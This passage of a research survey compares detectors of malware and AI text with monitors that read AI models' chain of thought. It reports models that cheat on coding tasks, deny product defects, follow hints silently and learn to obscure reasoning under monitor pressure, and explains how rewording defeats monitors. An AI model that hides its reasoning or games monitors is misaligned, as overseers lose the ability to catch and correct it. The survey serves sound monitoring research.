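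The specificity of the description can greatly change a monitor's score. On the intervention test with science questions, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 99.5 with the specific description and 27.6 with the broad one, while Grok 4.6 fell from 78.7 to 20.1. OwlSight scored 100 with both. The broad description sometimes works better. In a separate benchmark on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 11 with the specific description and 58 with the broad one. The two descriptions differ in meaning, so these changes aren't due to wording alone, but it is still worth testing several versions of a monitor's instructions.

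### Rewording the reasoning

Yan and colleagues tested whether a monitor's verdict changes when the reasoning is reworded but keeps its meaning, which is the version of the question closest to evasion. They had the reasoning rewritten in more neutral language, with fewer explicit signs of the behaviour that OwlSight was looking for, and kept the labels and the threshold fixed. The table shows G-mean² × 100 for some of the behaviours.

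| Behaviour | Specific description, original | Specific description, reworded | Broad description, original | Broad description, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 75 | 34 | 75 | 29 |
| Sabotage | 84 | 73 | 70 | 48 |
| Privacy leaks | 76 | 73 | 65 | 61 |
| Jailbreaks | 93 | 91 | 91 | 89 |
| Hallucination | 89 | 90 | 83 | 83 |
| Deception | 40 | 43 | 37 | 39 |
| Average of all 11 categories | 70 | 63 | 67 | 56 |

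Yan and colleagues describe OwlSight as robust, which is reasonable for most of these behaviours but not for sycophancy. If the monitor is equally accurate on target cases and other cases, a score of 75 means it is right about 86% of the time, and a score of 29 means about 54%. Sycophancy and sabotage account for more than nine-tenths of the net fall across the ten categories with separate published scores, so the average doesn't show how severe the loss is for sycophancy or that the loss for sabotage is substantial.

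The sycophancy result may not be due only to wording either. In one of the paper's examples, the evidence of sycophancy is the model's statement that B is correct "according to the insider". Yan and colleagues intended to preserve the meaning, but if neutral wording removes that phrase, it also removes the reason for the answer, and no reader could recover it from what is left.

Shortening the reasoning without trying to disguise it lowered the average from 70 to 66 with specific descriptions and from 67 to 61 with broad ones. Sycophancy scores hardly changed, so the problem there was the loss of explicit signs rather than rewriting itself.

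The other detailed test, in *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026), looked at coding agents that notice a problem and carry on without resolving it. One agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influence which others, and had been told that nothing influences the variable U. Its analysis showed two influences on U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the instructions, then simply reversed the two links and failed the task.

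Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of 44 runs by one agent and flag this pattern. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. Counting words such as "however" and "contradicts" separated failures from successes about as well. Since a rewrite can easily remove such words, they checked whether Claude's flags depended on them too. They took eight flagged runs and softened the wording about conflict in the agent's reasoning, but left its actions and their results unchanged.

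All eight runs stayed flagged, including the one about the variable U, where the rewrite had removed the word "contradicts". The judge reported the same type of conflict as before in five of the eight. With so few cases, the true share of flags lost to such rewording could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Two of the runs appeared as examples in the judge's instructions, and without them the limit rises to 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both the rewording and the judging, so its own phrasing may have been easy for it to interpret. All eight runs had been flagged before the rewording, so the test couldn't detect new false alarms.

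The two monitors also had different evidence. Pandya and colleagues' judge could see what the agent did after noticing the problem, and the rewording didn't change that. OwlSight reads the task and the reasoning but not the final answer or the results of any actions, so it has nothing else to rely on when the reasoning changes. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) found that monitors were much weaker when the reasoning had been rewritten and the actions looked clean.

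These few tests are a poor basis for estimating how well a monitor would work in use. They cover different monitors and behaviours. Studies of output judges now report a noise floor, but none is given for OwlSight's scores or the eight coding runs. Malware researchers have tested detectors on thousands of rewritten programs, but there is no comparable test of monitors on rewritten reasoning.

### Paraphrase as a test for hidden content

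Paraphrasing can also help check the reasoning itself. A model might learn to store information in its choice of words that it can use but a reader wouldn't notice. A paraphrase should destroy that information and keep the visible meaning. If the model can no longer reach its answer from the paraphrase, it may have depended on something other than the visible meaning.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They start with a question and let the model write its reasoning and an answer. They record p_orig, the probability that the model gives this answer after its own reasoning. Another model then paraphrases the reasoning at about the same length, and they record p_para, the probability of the same answer after the paraphrase. The score, which they call paraphrasability, is

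Para = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig)

The score is 0 if the paraphrase makes no difference, and it approaches −1 as the probability of the answer falls toward 0. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.125, the score is −0.5. Scores near 0 are healthy, and scores that stay negative over many questions suggest that the model relies on the exact wording.

The formula exaggerates small changes when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 also scores −0.5, even though the model would still almost always give the same answer, so a single negative score means little. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the scores for a whole set of questions with those of a healthy version of the same model.

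To check that the measure works, they trained a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to write its reasoning in a fixed code on puzzles involving strings of digits, calendar dates and grids. Another small model had solved at most 18% of these puzzles without written reasoning and at least 92.5% with it, so solving them depended heavily on the reasoning. As training went on, paraphrasing the coded reasoning reduced the probability of the answer more than it did for the healthy model, as expected. This difference was clearest early in training and later faded, particularly on the grid puzzles. The researchers also had difficulty teaching the model the code without making it less accurate, which may have distorted some of the results.

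A perfect score doesn't show that the reasoning is honest, because a model that ignored its written reasoning and worked out the answer internally would be unaffected by a paraphrase. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure how the probability of the answer changes when the reasoning is removed and when it is replaced with unrelated reasoning. A low score can also result from paraphrasing errors, since dropping a step or miscopying a number makes the answer less likely. Scores were similar when Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced GPT-4o-mini as the paraphraser, so the results don't seem to depend on one model's errors. But these results all come from models that the researchers had trained to have the fault, and a code that developed by itself might be harder to detect.

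### Reasoning that leaves something out

A better monitor may recognize a fact that has been reworded, but if the reasoning omits the fact, the monitor needs evidence from elsewhere. The extreme case is a model that writes no reasoning at all. When Pandya and colleagues repeated their study with a second agent, 13 of its 43 runs contained no written reasoning. The judge had nothing to flag in those 13 runs, and 8 of them failed.

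The best evidence on omission comes from experiments with hints. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues ran one such experiment only on Google's Gemini models. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) extended it to 11 models from six families. They gave each model 60 difficult multiple-choice science questions that it could usually answer, and added a hint pointing to a wrong option. Simple hints stated the option, while complex hints required a calculation to identify it. A language model then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

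When a simple hint pointed to a wrong option, all 11 models chose that option without acknowledging the hint more often than they chose it when there was no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points, for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. When models used a complex hint, they generally worked through the calculation in their reasoning, where a monitor could see it.

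The result supports the argument that hard tasks force models to write out their reasoning, but Dhoot and Hao acknowledge other possible explanations. The models might have been unable to work out the complex hints, or less inclined to follow them, and a model that ignores a hint has no influence to conceal. Inability is the less likely explanation, because nearly all the models could work out such hints in a further experiment that allowed them to reason in writing, but they may still have been less willing to use them.

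How often a model follows hints is also separate from how often it conceals that it did. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but concealed them about as often as average, while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often but concealed them the most. A model that seldom follows hints but hides it when it does may be a worse problem for a monitor than one that follows them often and admits it.

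Whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model. Most of the models needed it to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models improve, fewer tasks will probably require it. Even when models could work out a hint silently, they usually didn't hide it, and no combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%. However, this appears to be a tendency that training could remove.

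*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that difficulty may not be enough protection even now. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* collects nine tasks in which the reasoning omits or misrepresents what caused a behaviour. Leading language models with carefully optimised instructions often did no better than chance on these tasks, and neither did human reviewers. The researchers chose the tasks because reading the reasoning fails there, so the results don't show how common such failures are. But since people also failed, a monitor completely insensitive to wording would probably not have done much better.

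## Who does the rewriting, and what do they know about the detector?

Malware authors come closest to the attacker that most experiments assume. They have a strong motive to evade detection, and for years they could pay to test each new version privately against real antivirus products. People who rewrite AI text range from students who check their drafts with a detector to people who don't know their work will be run through one. A monitored AI model usually gets no verdicts from its monitor while it works, but it can get many during training if its developer uses them to reward or penalise it.

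| Rewriter | Motive | Access to verdicts | Number of tries | Cost of a failed try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware author | Money or a government's aims | Yes, through testing services | Many | Low in private; on a public scanner, defenders get a copy |
| Writer hiding AI use | Passing the text off as their own | Often, by checking drafts | Many before submission, usually one after | None before submission; possibly a misconduct case after |
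| Honest editor | Better prose | Seldom looks | One | A false accusation |
| AI model in training | None needed | Only if the developer trains on them | Thousands or more | A lower reward, which alters later attempts |
| AI model in use | Any aim its developer would object to | Usually none, unless the monitor blocks an action | Many, but usually without learning between them | Investigation, retraining or shutdown |

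### Academic attackers and real ones

Researchers often give the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, as in the DREBIN experiment. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers accept such assumptions too easily, while expecting any new defence to be almost perfect. Their main example is a published attack on a model that looks for hospital staff who open patient records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra record requests to disguise an improper one. All the extra requests went undetected when the attacker had the hospital's full access log, but only 25% did when the attacker had a partial log. Even the partial log is unrealistic, since Eykholt and colleagues estimate that it would cover 24,749 requests a week, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would know of about 140.

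Real attackers seem to use cruder methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a working detector for phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. The study found a few pages altered to evade detection, but they used blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than any attack from the research literature.

They also review four documented cases. Criminals carried out only one, a tax fraud in China that used faked video to fool a facial recognition system. The only malware case was a test that the security company Kaspersky ran on its own detector. In another, the email security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the emails it scanned, so researchers could collect the scores and train a copy of the model. In all four cases, someone could have queried the detector or a copy of it as often as they liked.

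Eykholt and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders watch for the probing that comes before an attack. In their experiments on image classifiers, attacks needed 7 to 72 queries on average, most of them nearly identical. An alarm triggered by similar queries stopped 59% to 93% of attacks, depending on the attack and the classifier. Attackers who mixed in harmless queries succeeded more often, but they needed many more queries and had to guess how far back the alarm's records went.

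Malware writers, however, have been able to buy unlimited private testing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes a site that ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users at its height. It let them check whether antivirus software would detect their malware. Legitimate scanning services share uploaded files with antivirus companies, but Scan4you promised not to. One customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops. The developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4you into it.

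In 2025, police seized the website of AVCheck, a successor to Scan4you that Dutch police called one of the largest services of its kind, The Record reported. Criminals disguised their malware, tested it on AVCheck or a similar service, and released it only once it went undetected, according to *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

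Here the attacker rewrites adaptively and sees only verdicts, much like the attacker Song and colleagues simulated. Eykholt and colleagues' criticism therefore applies more to experiments that assume perfect knowledge of a classifier than to those that assume many tries without penalty. Their alarm for detecting probing probably wouldn't have helped against Scan4you either, because the antivirus companies didn't receive the files its customers tested.

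Testing on a public scanner is riskier. CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, describes two files on VirusTotal that appeared to be test versions of a program for stealing from bank customers. Their maker had used a tool meant to stop language models from analysing code, but nineteen antivirus engines still flagged each file, and the security firm SentinelLabs was able to study both.

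### Malware that uses a language model

Malware could use a language model to rewrite itself after each infection, so that no two copies looked alike. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an early attempt, PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025. One version was designed to rewrite its whole source code every hour using Google's Gemini model. But PROMPTFLUX was still in development, its author had switched off its self-update function, and it couldn't yet compromise a victim's device.

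Google says PROMPTFLUX requests new code on a schedule, not in response to a detector's verdict. Such a program would change often but would get no feedback on which changes evaded detection. A malware author with a private testing service has that feedback, which is an advantage even if the author writes every version by hand.

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group saw using a language model in a live operation. A Russian government-backed group used it against Ukraine to collect documents and information about infected computers. The malware got the commands it needed from a language model but didn't rewrite itself.

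By May 2026, attackers were also using language models to disguise malware before releasing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian groups used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless decoy code written by a language model. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. In CANFAIL, the model had left comments marking some blocks of code as unused, which helped analysts recognise them as filler. The decoys resemble the unused code that Pierazzi and colleagues added to Android apps, but the attackers needn't have known anything about a particular classifier to add them. Google calls such uses of AI "often experimental".

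### Writers who hide AI use and writers who don't

A writer who wants to hide AI use can often get a detector's verdict more easily than a malware author can, because some AI-text detectors are open to anyone. Checking a draft takes little effort, and the writer can keep failed drafts private. When submitting an essay, however, a student usually has one chance, may not know which detector the school uses, and may face a misconduct case if it flags the essay.

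If a text passes one detector, that is weak evidence that it will pass another, as the conflicting results for Undetectable AI showed. Someone who buys a humanizer also relies on its maker to have tested it, and the product may be out of date if the detectors have changed since. But a writer can read the result and reject a version that has lost its meaning, as StealthRL's paraphrases often had.

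Honest editors may use the same tools for other reasons, such as improving an abstract written in a second language. They have no reason to check their text with a detector first, so they are the least likely to discover that it would be flagged. Pangram flagged most of the human-written abstracts that Gemini had polished. A detector works only from the text, which could be the same whether the writer was hiding AI use or saw nothing to hide. Evasion rates from adaptive paraphrase are therefore of little use for judging the risk to honest editors, for whom the false-positive rate matters more.

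### Can a model control what it writes in its reasoning?

When a monitor reads a chain of thought, the text was written by the model being monitored. A model pursuing an aim its developer would object to would have a reason not to reveal that aim there, but it might not be able to hide it.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this ability in 13 reasoning models. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by combining questions from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. A model's controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction, and scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models generally understood the instructions and often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to follow them, but continued to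 fail.

Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less when they reasoned for longer. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability is currently unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring, and said it would report the measure for future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

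These tests measure how well a model obeys a user's instruction, as a proxy for whether it could hide a harmful aim of its own, which is harder to test. A model that lacks this kind of control may still be hard to monitor. In Dhoot and Hao's experiments, models followed hints without mentioning them, although nobody had asked them to keep the hints out of their reasoning.

If a model's control over its reasoning makes it harder to monitor, the models with the most control should be the least monitorable. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) tested this across 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*. They measured how well each model followed eight instructions about its reasoning. Two were to leave something out (a given word or all first-person expressions), and six were to add something, such as a number before each sentence, or to change the style, for instance by writing in Spanish.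 They compared the results with each model's scores on six of OpenAI's monitorability tests.

They used the Spearman correlation ρ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The expected negative relation appeared only in places:

| Monitorability test | Leaving a word out | Avoiding the first person | Adding text or changing style |
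|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions: which theorems did the model use? | −0.55 | −0.37 | 0.29 to 0.74 |
| Science questions: did a hint influence the answer? | −0.35 | −0.13 | 0.01 to 0.43 |

On these two tests, models better at leaving things out were harder to monitor, while models better at adding text or changing style were easier to monitor. This pattern did not hold on other tests. Two showed mostly weak relations between these skills and monitorability. On a test in which the model lacked an image it needed, models better at leaving things out were slightly harder to monitor, and results for the other instructions were mixed. On Scruples, the sycophancy test, models better at any of the eight kinds of control were easier to monitor.

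With only 12 models, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.59 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The −0.55 falls short, and a few of the 48 correlations would reach that threshold by chance. Scores on some tests were also bunched near the top or bottom of the scale, which makes the rankings unreliable. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore call their results descriptive and don't claim that either kind of control causes a change in monitorability.

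The distinction between leaving things out and adding them still makes sense, because a model hiding a motive would have to omit it, and writing in Spanish wouldn't help. But Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), cited by Van Deventer and colleagues, complicate the distinction. They trained models on documents about monitoring and found that controllability did predict which ones later obscured their reasoning. One of the predictive skills was starting each sentence with a set phrase, which is a form of adding. A single average score for controllability is therefore a poor safety indicator, and a low one may be falsely reassuring, because many of the tests require an unusual format from the first word, whereas misleading reasoning could begin normally.

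### How training can act like repeated tries

A model may come to hide its reasoning without planning to. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards more common. If a monitor's alarm lowers the reward, training favours attempts that don't set off the alarm. An attempt can avoid the alarm because the model behaved well or because its reasoning didn't reveal that it behaved badly, and both earn the same reward.

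Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a programming task, a model cheats openly 100 times and cheats without mentioning it 5 times. Penalizing visible cheating makes open cheating less common, but silent cheating still gets the full reward for appearing to solve the task. If cheating is easier than solving the task honestly, training may make silent cheating more common until it replaces the open kind. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, which the developer could mistake for better behaviour.

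In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning could learn to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to see. This resembles training a paraphraser against AI-text detectors. The model gets a verdict on every attempt and a practically unlimited number of attempts, both of which a malware author has to buy. Even a failed attempt helps, because the low reward steers the model away from whatever exposed it.

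Training can also weaken monitoring less directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which rewarding only a model's outputs led it to obscure its reasoning, including on tasks it hadn't trained on. The paper also reproduces the experiment by Haskins and colleagues, in which a model read documents describing a monitor and the threat of shutdown if the monitor caught it planning to conceal product defects. The model learned to deny defects while making its reasoning less revealing, although the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning and the model received neither verdicts from the monitor nor penalties for what it wrote.

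In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advised developers to prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and to avoid training them for any purpose other than better outputs and actions. It also declined to recommend that companies publish their models' internal reasoning, because public attention might push companies to tidy it up. The Forum allows for exceptions such as process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers. Process supervision may make models safer in other ways, and could turn out to be worth some loss of monitorability.

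OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training gives the model fewer tries against the monitor, but perhaps not zero. A developer that discards each version of a model that the monitor flags, and releases the first one that passes, is also selecting for models that pass the monitor, though much more weakly than reinforcement learning does, because a company trains only a few versions.

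### Training a model to be easier to monitor

AI developers have one advantage over antivirus companies because they train the model they monitor. They can at least try to make its reasoning more informative, as Anwar and colleagues did, whereas an antivirus company can't train malware authors to write programs that are easier to detect.

They wanted the chain of thought to say as much as possible about the output that follows it. For a prompt X, reasoning Z and output O, the quantity they maximise is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. To estimate it, they sample n attempts at the same prompt and give attempt i the reward

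rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here |oᵢ| is the length of output oᵢ, and π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) is the probability that the model gives output oᵢ after the reasoning from attempt k. The reward is high when an output is likely after its own reasoning but unlikely after the reasoning from other attempts.

In an example with four attempts, each output is one token long. If the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other attempts, the average is 0.275 and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If its probability is 0.8 after all four, the reward is 0, because a reader learns no more about the output from the first attempt's reasoning than from the others'.

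The reward also has a ceiling, so the model gains nothing by making its most informative reasoning more informative, and training concentrates on the less informative cases. A model could still raise its reward by inventing a private code, in which an innocent phrase always came before a certain kind of output. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, but leave it free to change what reasoning it writes.

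This training doesn't use a monitor. If the reward came from a monitor's verdicts, the model might learn what that monitor misses, the problem Baker and colleagues found. Anwar and colleagues also point out that developers can't label examples of misbehaviour they haven't thought of, whereas information about the output should help with whatever a monitor later looks for. Earlier attempts to reward models directly for being easy to monitor produced only limited and inconsistent gains, possibly because a yes-or-no verdict gives a model little information about how to change its reasoning. A model trained without a monitor could still learn to evade one, but this training removes the most obvious way to learn.

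Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. Two of these models misbehaved and concealed it. One had been rewarded in training for passing the visible tests and evading a monitor, and it cheated on programming tasks. The other was the customer-support model that denied product defects.

| | Cheating on programming tasks | Denying product defects |
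|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour before | 86.3% of attempts | 55.6% of replies about defective products |
| Misbehaviour after | 26.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of misbehaviour the monitor caught, before | 1.4% | 39.5% |
| Share of misbehaviour the monitor caught, after | 37.4% | 93.1% |

Misbehaviour became rarer, and the monitor caught more of what remained. Multiplying the rate of misbehaviour by the share the monitor missed gives a rough estimate that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to 17%, and undetected denials from about 34% of replies to 2%. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating on programming tasks, but its false-positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%) but also wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest attempts.

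Much of the benefit came from better behaviour, which the training objective doesn't directly target. In the programming experiment, the share of correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because the model more often wrote the kind of reasoning that had led to correct code before the training. Behaviour might not improve in a model whose informative reasoning led to bad behaviour.

Developers often train models to reason briefly because long reasoning is expensive, but brevity can remove steps that a monitor needs. The third experiment tested this more ordinary cause of lost monitorability. When Anwar and colleagues shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, its average score for legibility and coverage on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping about four-fifths of the reduction in length. On two other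 sets of questions, it recovered 42.4% and 23.6% of the loss. According to the paper's abstract, the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, but it recovered less than half on these two sets.

The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors predicted from part of the reasoning whether the model's reply would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe replies, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points from starting levels between 61% and 68%. In a separate test, the training made the reasoning about twice as long, so easier monitoring may require more computing power.

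Training a model to write more informative reasoning might give it more control over what it reveals. Anwar and colleagues tested this on science questions and found no meaningful increase in controllability after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. They have not yet shown that the gains in informativeness survive later training or pressure to evade a monitor. The models that concealed misbehaviour did so because researchers had trained them to.

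## Does training on rewritten examples make a detector robust?

Training on rewritten examples usually makes a detector much better at catching the kind of rewriting it trained on, but may not help against other kinds. In malware research, it has reduced the success rate of some attacks from 90% or more to 5% or less. The evidence for AI-text detectors and AI monitors is weaker, and little of it comes from tests against an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector.

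### The training loop

Adversarial training means training a detector on inputs rewritten to fool it. A developer rewrites known malware to lower the detector's score, keeps the versions that get past it, labels them as malware, and retrains the detector on them together with unaltered programs. The developer then repeats the process on the new detector, which may have weaknesses that weren't found in the first round.

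In 2023, Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, wrote the goal as a formula. The developer looks for the detector settings θ that minimise

Σ [λ · M(x, θ) + (1 − λ) · L(f(x, θ), y)], where M(x, θ) = max L(f(x′, θ), y) over all x′ in P(x)

Here f(x, θ) is the detector's output for program x, and y is the correct label. The loss L grows as the output gets further from the label. P(x) is the set of permitted rewrites of x, and M is the loss for the rewrite that fools the detector most. The weight λ, commonly 0.5, balances rewritten programs against unaltered ones.

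Nobody can search all of P(x), so the developer trains the detector on the best rewrites that a particular attack finds in a limited time. Other rewrites in P(x) may still get past it.

### Random rewrites and rewrites chosen to evade

Lucas and colleagues retrained MalConv, the neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, against three kinds of rewriting. They then used 100 malicious files to attack each retrained version with full knowledge of it, with the detection threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

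| Kind of rewriting | Before retraining | After training on random rewrites | After training on rewrites chosen to evade (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving blocks of code | 90% | 78% | 5% |
| Replacing instructions with equivalents | 26% | 26% | 6% |
| Adding bytes at the end of the file | 84% | 79% | 30% |

Training on random rewrites barely helped, though they used the same kinds of change as the rewrites guided by the detector's score. The amount of rewriting doesn't fully explain the difference, because training on examples made with a single pass of code-moving aimed at the detector cut that attack's success rate to 30%, even though the attacker in the test could make up to 200 passes.

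More aggressive training could also make the detector worse. When Lucas and colleagues trained MalConv on files with larger amounts of added bytes, its detection rate on unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%, and the attacks succeeded more often. After a full round of training on the other two kinds of rewriting, the detection rate was still about 95%.

Some protection carried over between attacks. Training on moved code lowered the success rate of instruction replacement from 26% to about 15%, and of added bytes from 84% to about 65%. Training on all three kinds brought the success rates to 14%, 13% and 21%, but the detection rate on unaltered malware fell to 91%. Against a different set of changes, such as renamed sections, the original detector caught 23% of the files, and the detector trained on all three kinds caught more, but still only 49%.

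The amount of computing required had long discouraged this kind of training. For one of the attacks, making the rewritten programs one at a time would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues shortened the attacks, sped up the software and divided the work among more than 140 parallel processes, which reduced a full round of training to between one and ten days.

### Changes to features and changes to programs

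Malware also changes over time, so developers have to keep retraining their detectors even if nobody targets them. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies AdvDA, a detector that adapts every month. It turns each Windows program into an image, which a neural network classifies. Each update uses older labelled malware from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled programs, both malicious and harmless, from the current month. The researchers tested each version on the following month's malware.

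The detector faced two attacks. The first attacker knows everything about the detector and slightly alters every pixel of its input image, which may then not correspond to any program that runs. The second attacker sees only the detector's score and rewrites real programs so that some function calls go through added code first, without changing what the programs do.

Without adversarial training, the feature changes succeeded every time and the program changes 13% of the time. The same program-rewriting attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, so the attack itself isn't weak. Li and colleagues think AdvDA's image network largely ignores small, local changes.

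The next table compares the original detector with three retrained versions. Its figures are averages over five months and three false-positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. A "small" feature change is up to 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, and a "larger" one is up to 8.

| Rewriting used in training | Small feature changes succeed | Larger feature changes succeed | Program changes succeed | Unaltered malware caught | Training time per month |
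|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Small feature changes | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Program changes, recent malware only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Program changes, older and recent malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Each kind of training protected against the attack it used but not against the other. A detector trained on small feature changes still failed against most larger ones. Training on the larger changes cut their success rate to 12.1% at best, but the detector that achieved this caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

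This lack of transfer doesn't contradict the proof by Pierazzi and colleagues that if no permitted feature change fools a detector, no rewritten program does either. The proof only covers rewrites whose effects stay within the permitted feature changes. The feature training covered slight changes to every pixel, whereas rewriting a program alters a few parts of the image, possibly by a lot.

The last row also shows how a low attack success rate can mislead, because the rate counts only malware that the detector caught before the rewriting. If the rates in the table held for all the malware each version caught, the original detector would catch about 61% of malware after program changes, the version trained on recent malware 66%, and the version with the lowest attack success only 30%. The true figures are probably lower, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions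 had caught, which was presumably the easiest to detect.

### Training without building working programs

A defender can still train on changed features if a real program could cause the changes. *How to Train your Antivirus* did this with part of a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program did in an isolated environment, such as which files it opened and which commands it ran. An automated attacker could add entries to these reports and replace most kinds of existing ones, but couldn't remove any, since the malware might need those actions to work. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attacker's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%.

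The defender has an advantage here because an attacker must build a program that runs and still does its job, while a defender needs only the report such a program would produce. Editing the reports directly took about 45 hours, whereas running every rewritten program for 150 seconds would have made the training last about 7 years on the researchers' equipment.

However, the result depends on how well the list of permitted edits matches what attackers can do. The researchers excluded attackers who rewrite source code, although malware authors normally have their own source code. They also warn that adversarial training can weaken a detector against attacks it didn't train on, so they recommend training on every change an attacker could realistically make and no others.

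*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) uses artificial examples instead of rewritten programs to train a detector on new malware families, of which defenders may have only a few samples. The detector, MalConv, converts each program into 128 internal numbers before classifying it. Phantomware takes these numbers for harmless programs, shifts them towards the values typical of the new family, and labels the results as malware. Rullo retrained the last layer of MalConv on 50 of these artificial examples per family. Across 57 families, the number of new malware files detected rose from 510 to 558 out of 570.

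The retrained detectors also caught 1,886 of 1,961 rewritten malware files, or 96%. But the attacks had shaped those files to evade the original MalConv, so the test doesn't measure how easily someone could find new ways to evade the retrained versions. The false-positive rate also rose, from below 1% to between 1% and 8%. Part of the 96% may therefore come from the detectors flagging more programs of every kind, rather than from distinguishing malware from harmless programs more accurately.

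Rullo criticises earlier research for using the same attacks to create both the training and the test examples, because such tests can't show whether a detector will withstand a new attack. The criticism is sound in general but partly unfair to Lucas and colleagues, one of Rullo's examples, because they also tested their detectors on attacks left out of training. Results can be even weaker outside the laboratory. Montaruli and colleagues retrained a Python-package detector, and it improved much less on real uploads.

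Rullo also retrained MalConv on programs rewritten by 11 attacks, and detection was about as good as with Phantomware for all but five of the 23 families compared. The variety of the examples seemed to matter more than their number. For one family, the detector caught all ten test files after training on five examples from one attack, but only four after training on 49 examples from another.

### A text detector trained against a paraphraser

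RADAR, an AI-text detector from 2023, trained in a similar contest, in which a paraphraser learned to lower the detector's score while the detector learned to recognise the paraphraser's output. Ordinary paraphrase still has little effect on RADAR. In the 2026 test by Perrone and Romano, having a model rewrite its own text lowered RADAR's detection rate by about 2 percentage points, compared with more than 10 for Binoculars, which had no such training.

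RADAR misses many AI-written texts even when nobody has altered them, so Binoculars still caught more of the rewritten ones. Perrone and Romano didn't optimise the rewriting against RADAR, so their test can't show how well it would detect text from a new paraphraser trained to evade it.

### Guards trained to ignore wording

Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give every paraphrase of a reply the same safety score. They scored each paraphrase with the guard and chose a single target score for the whole set. Training then reduced the average distance between the scores and the target:

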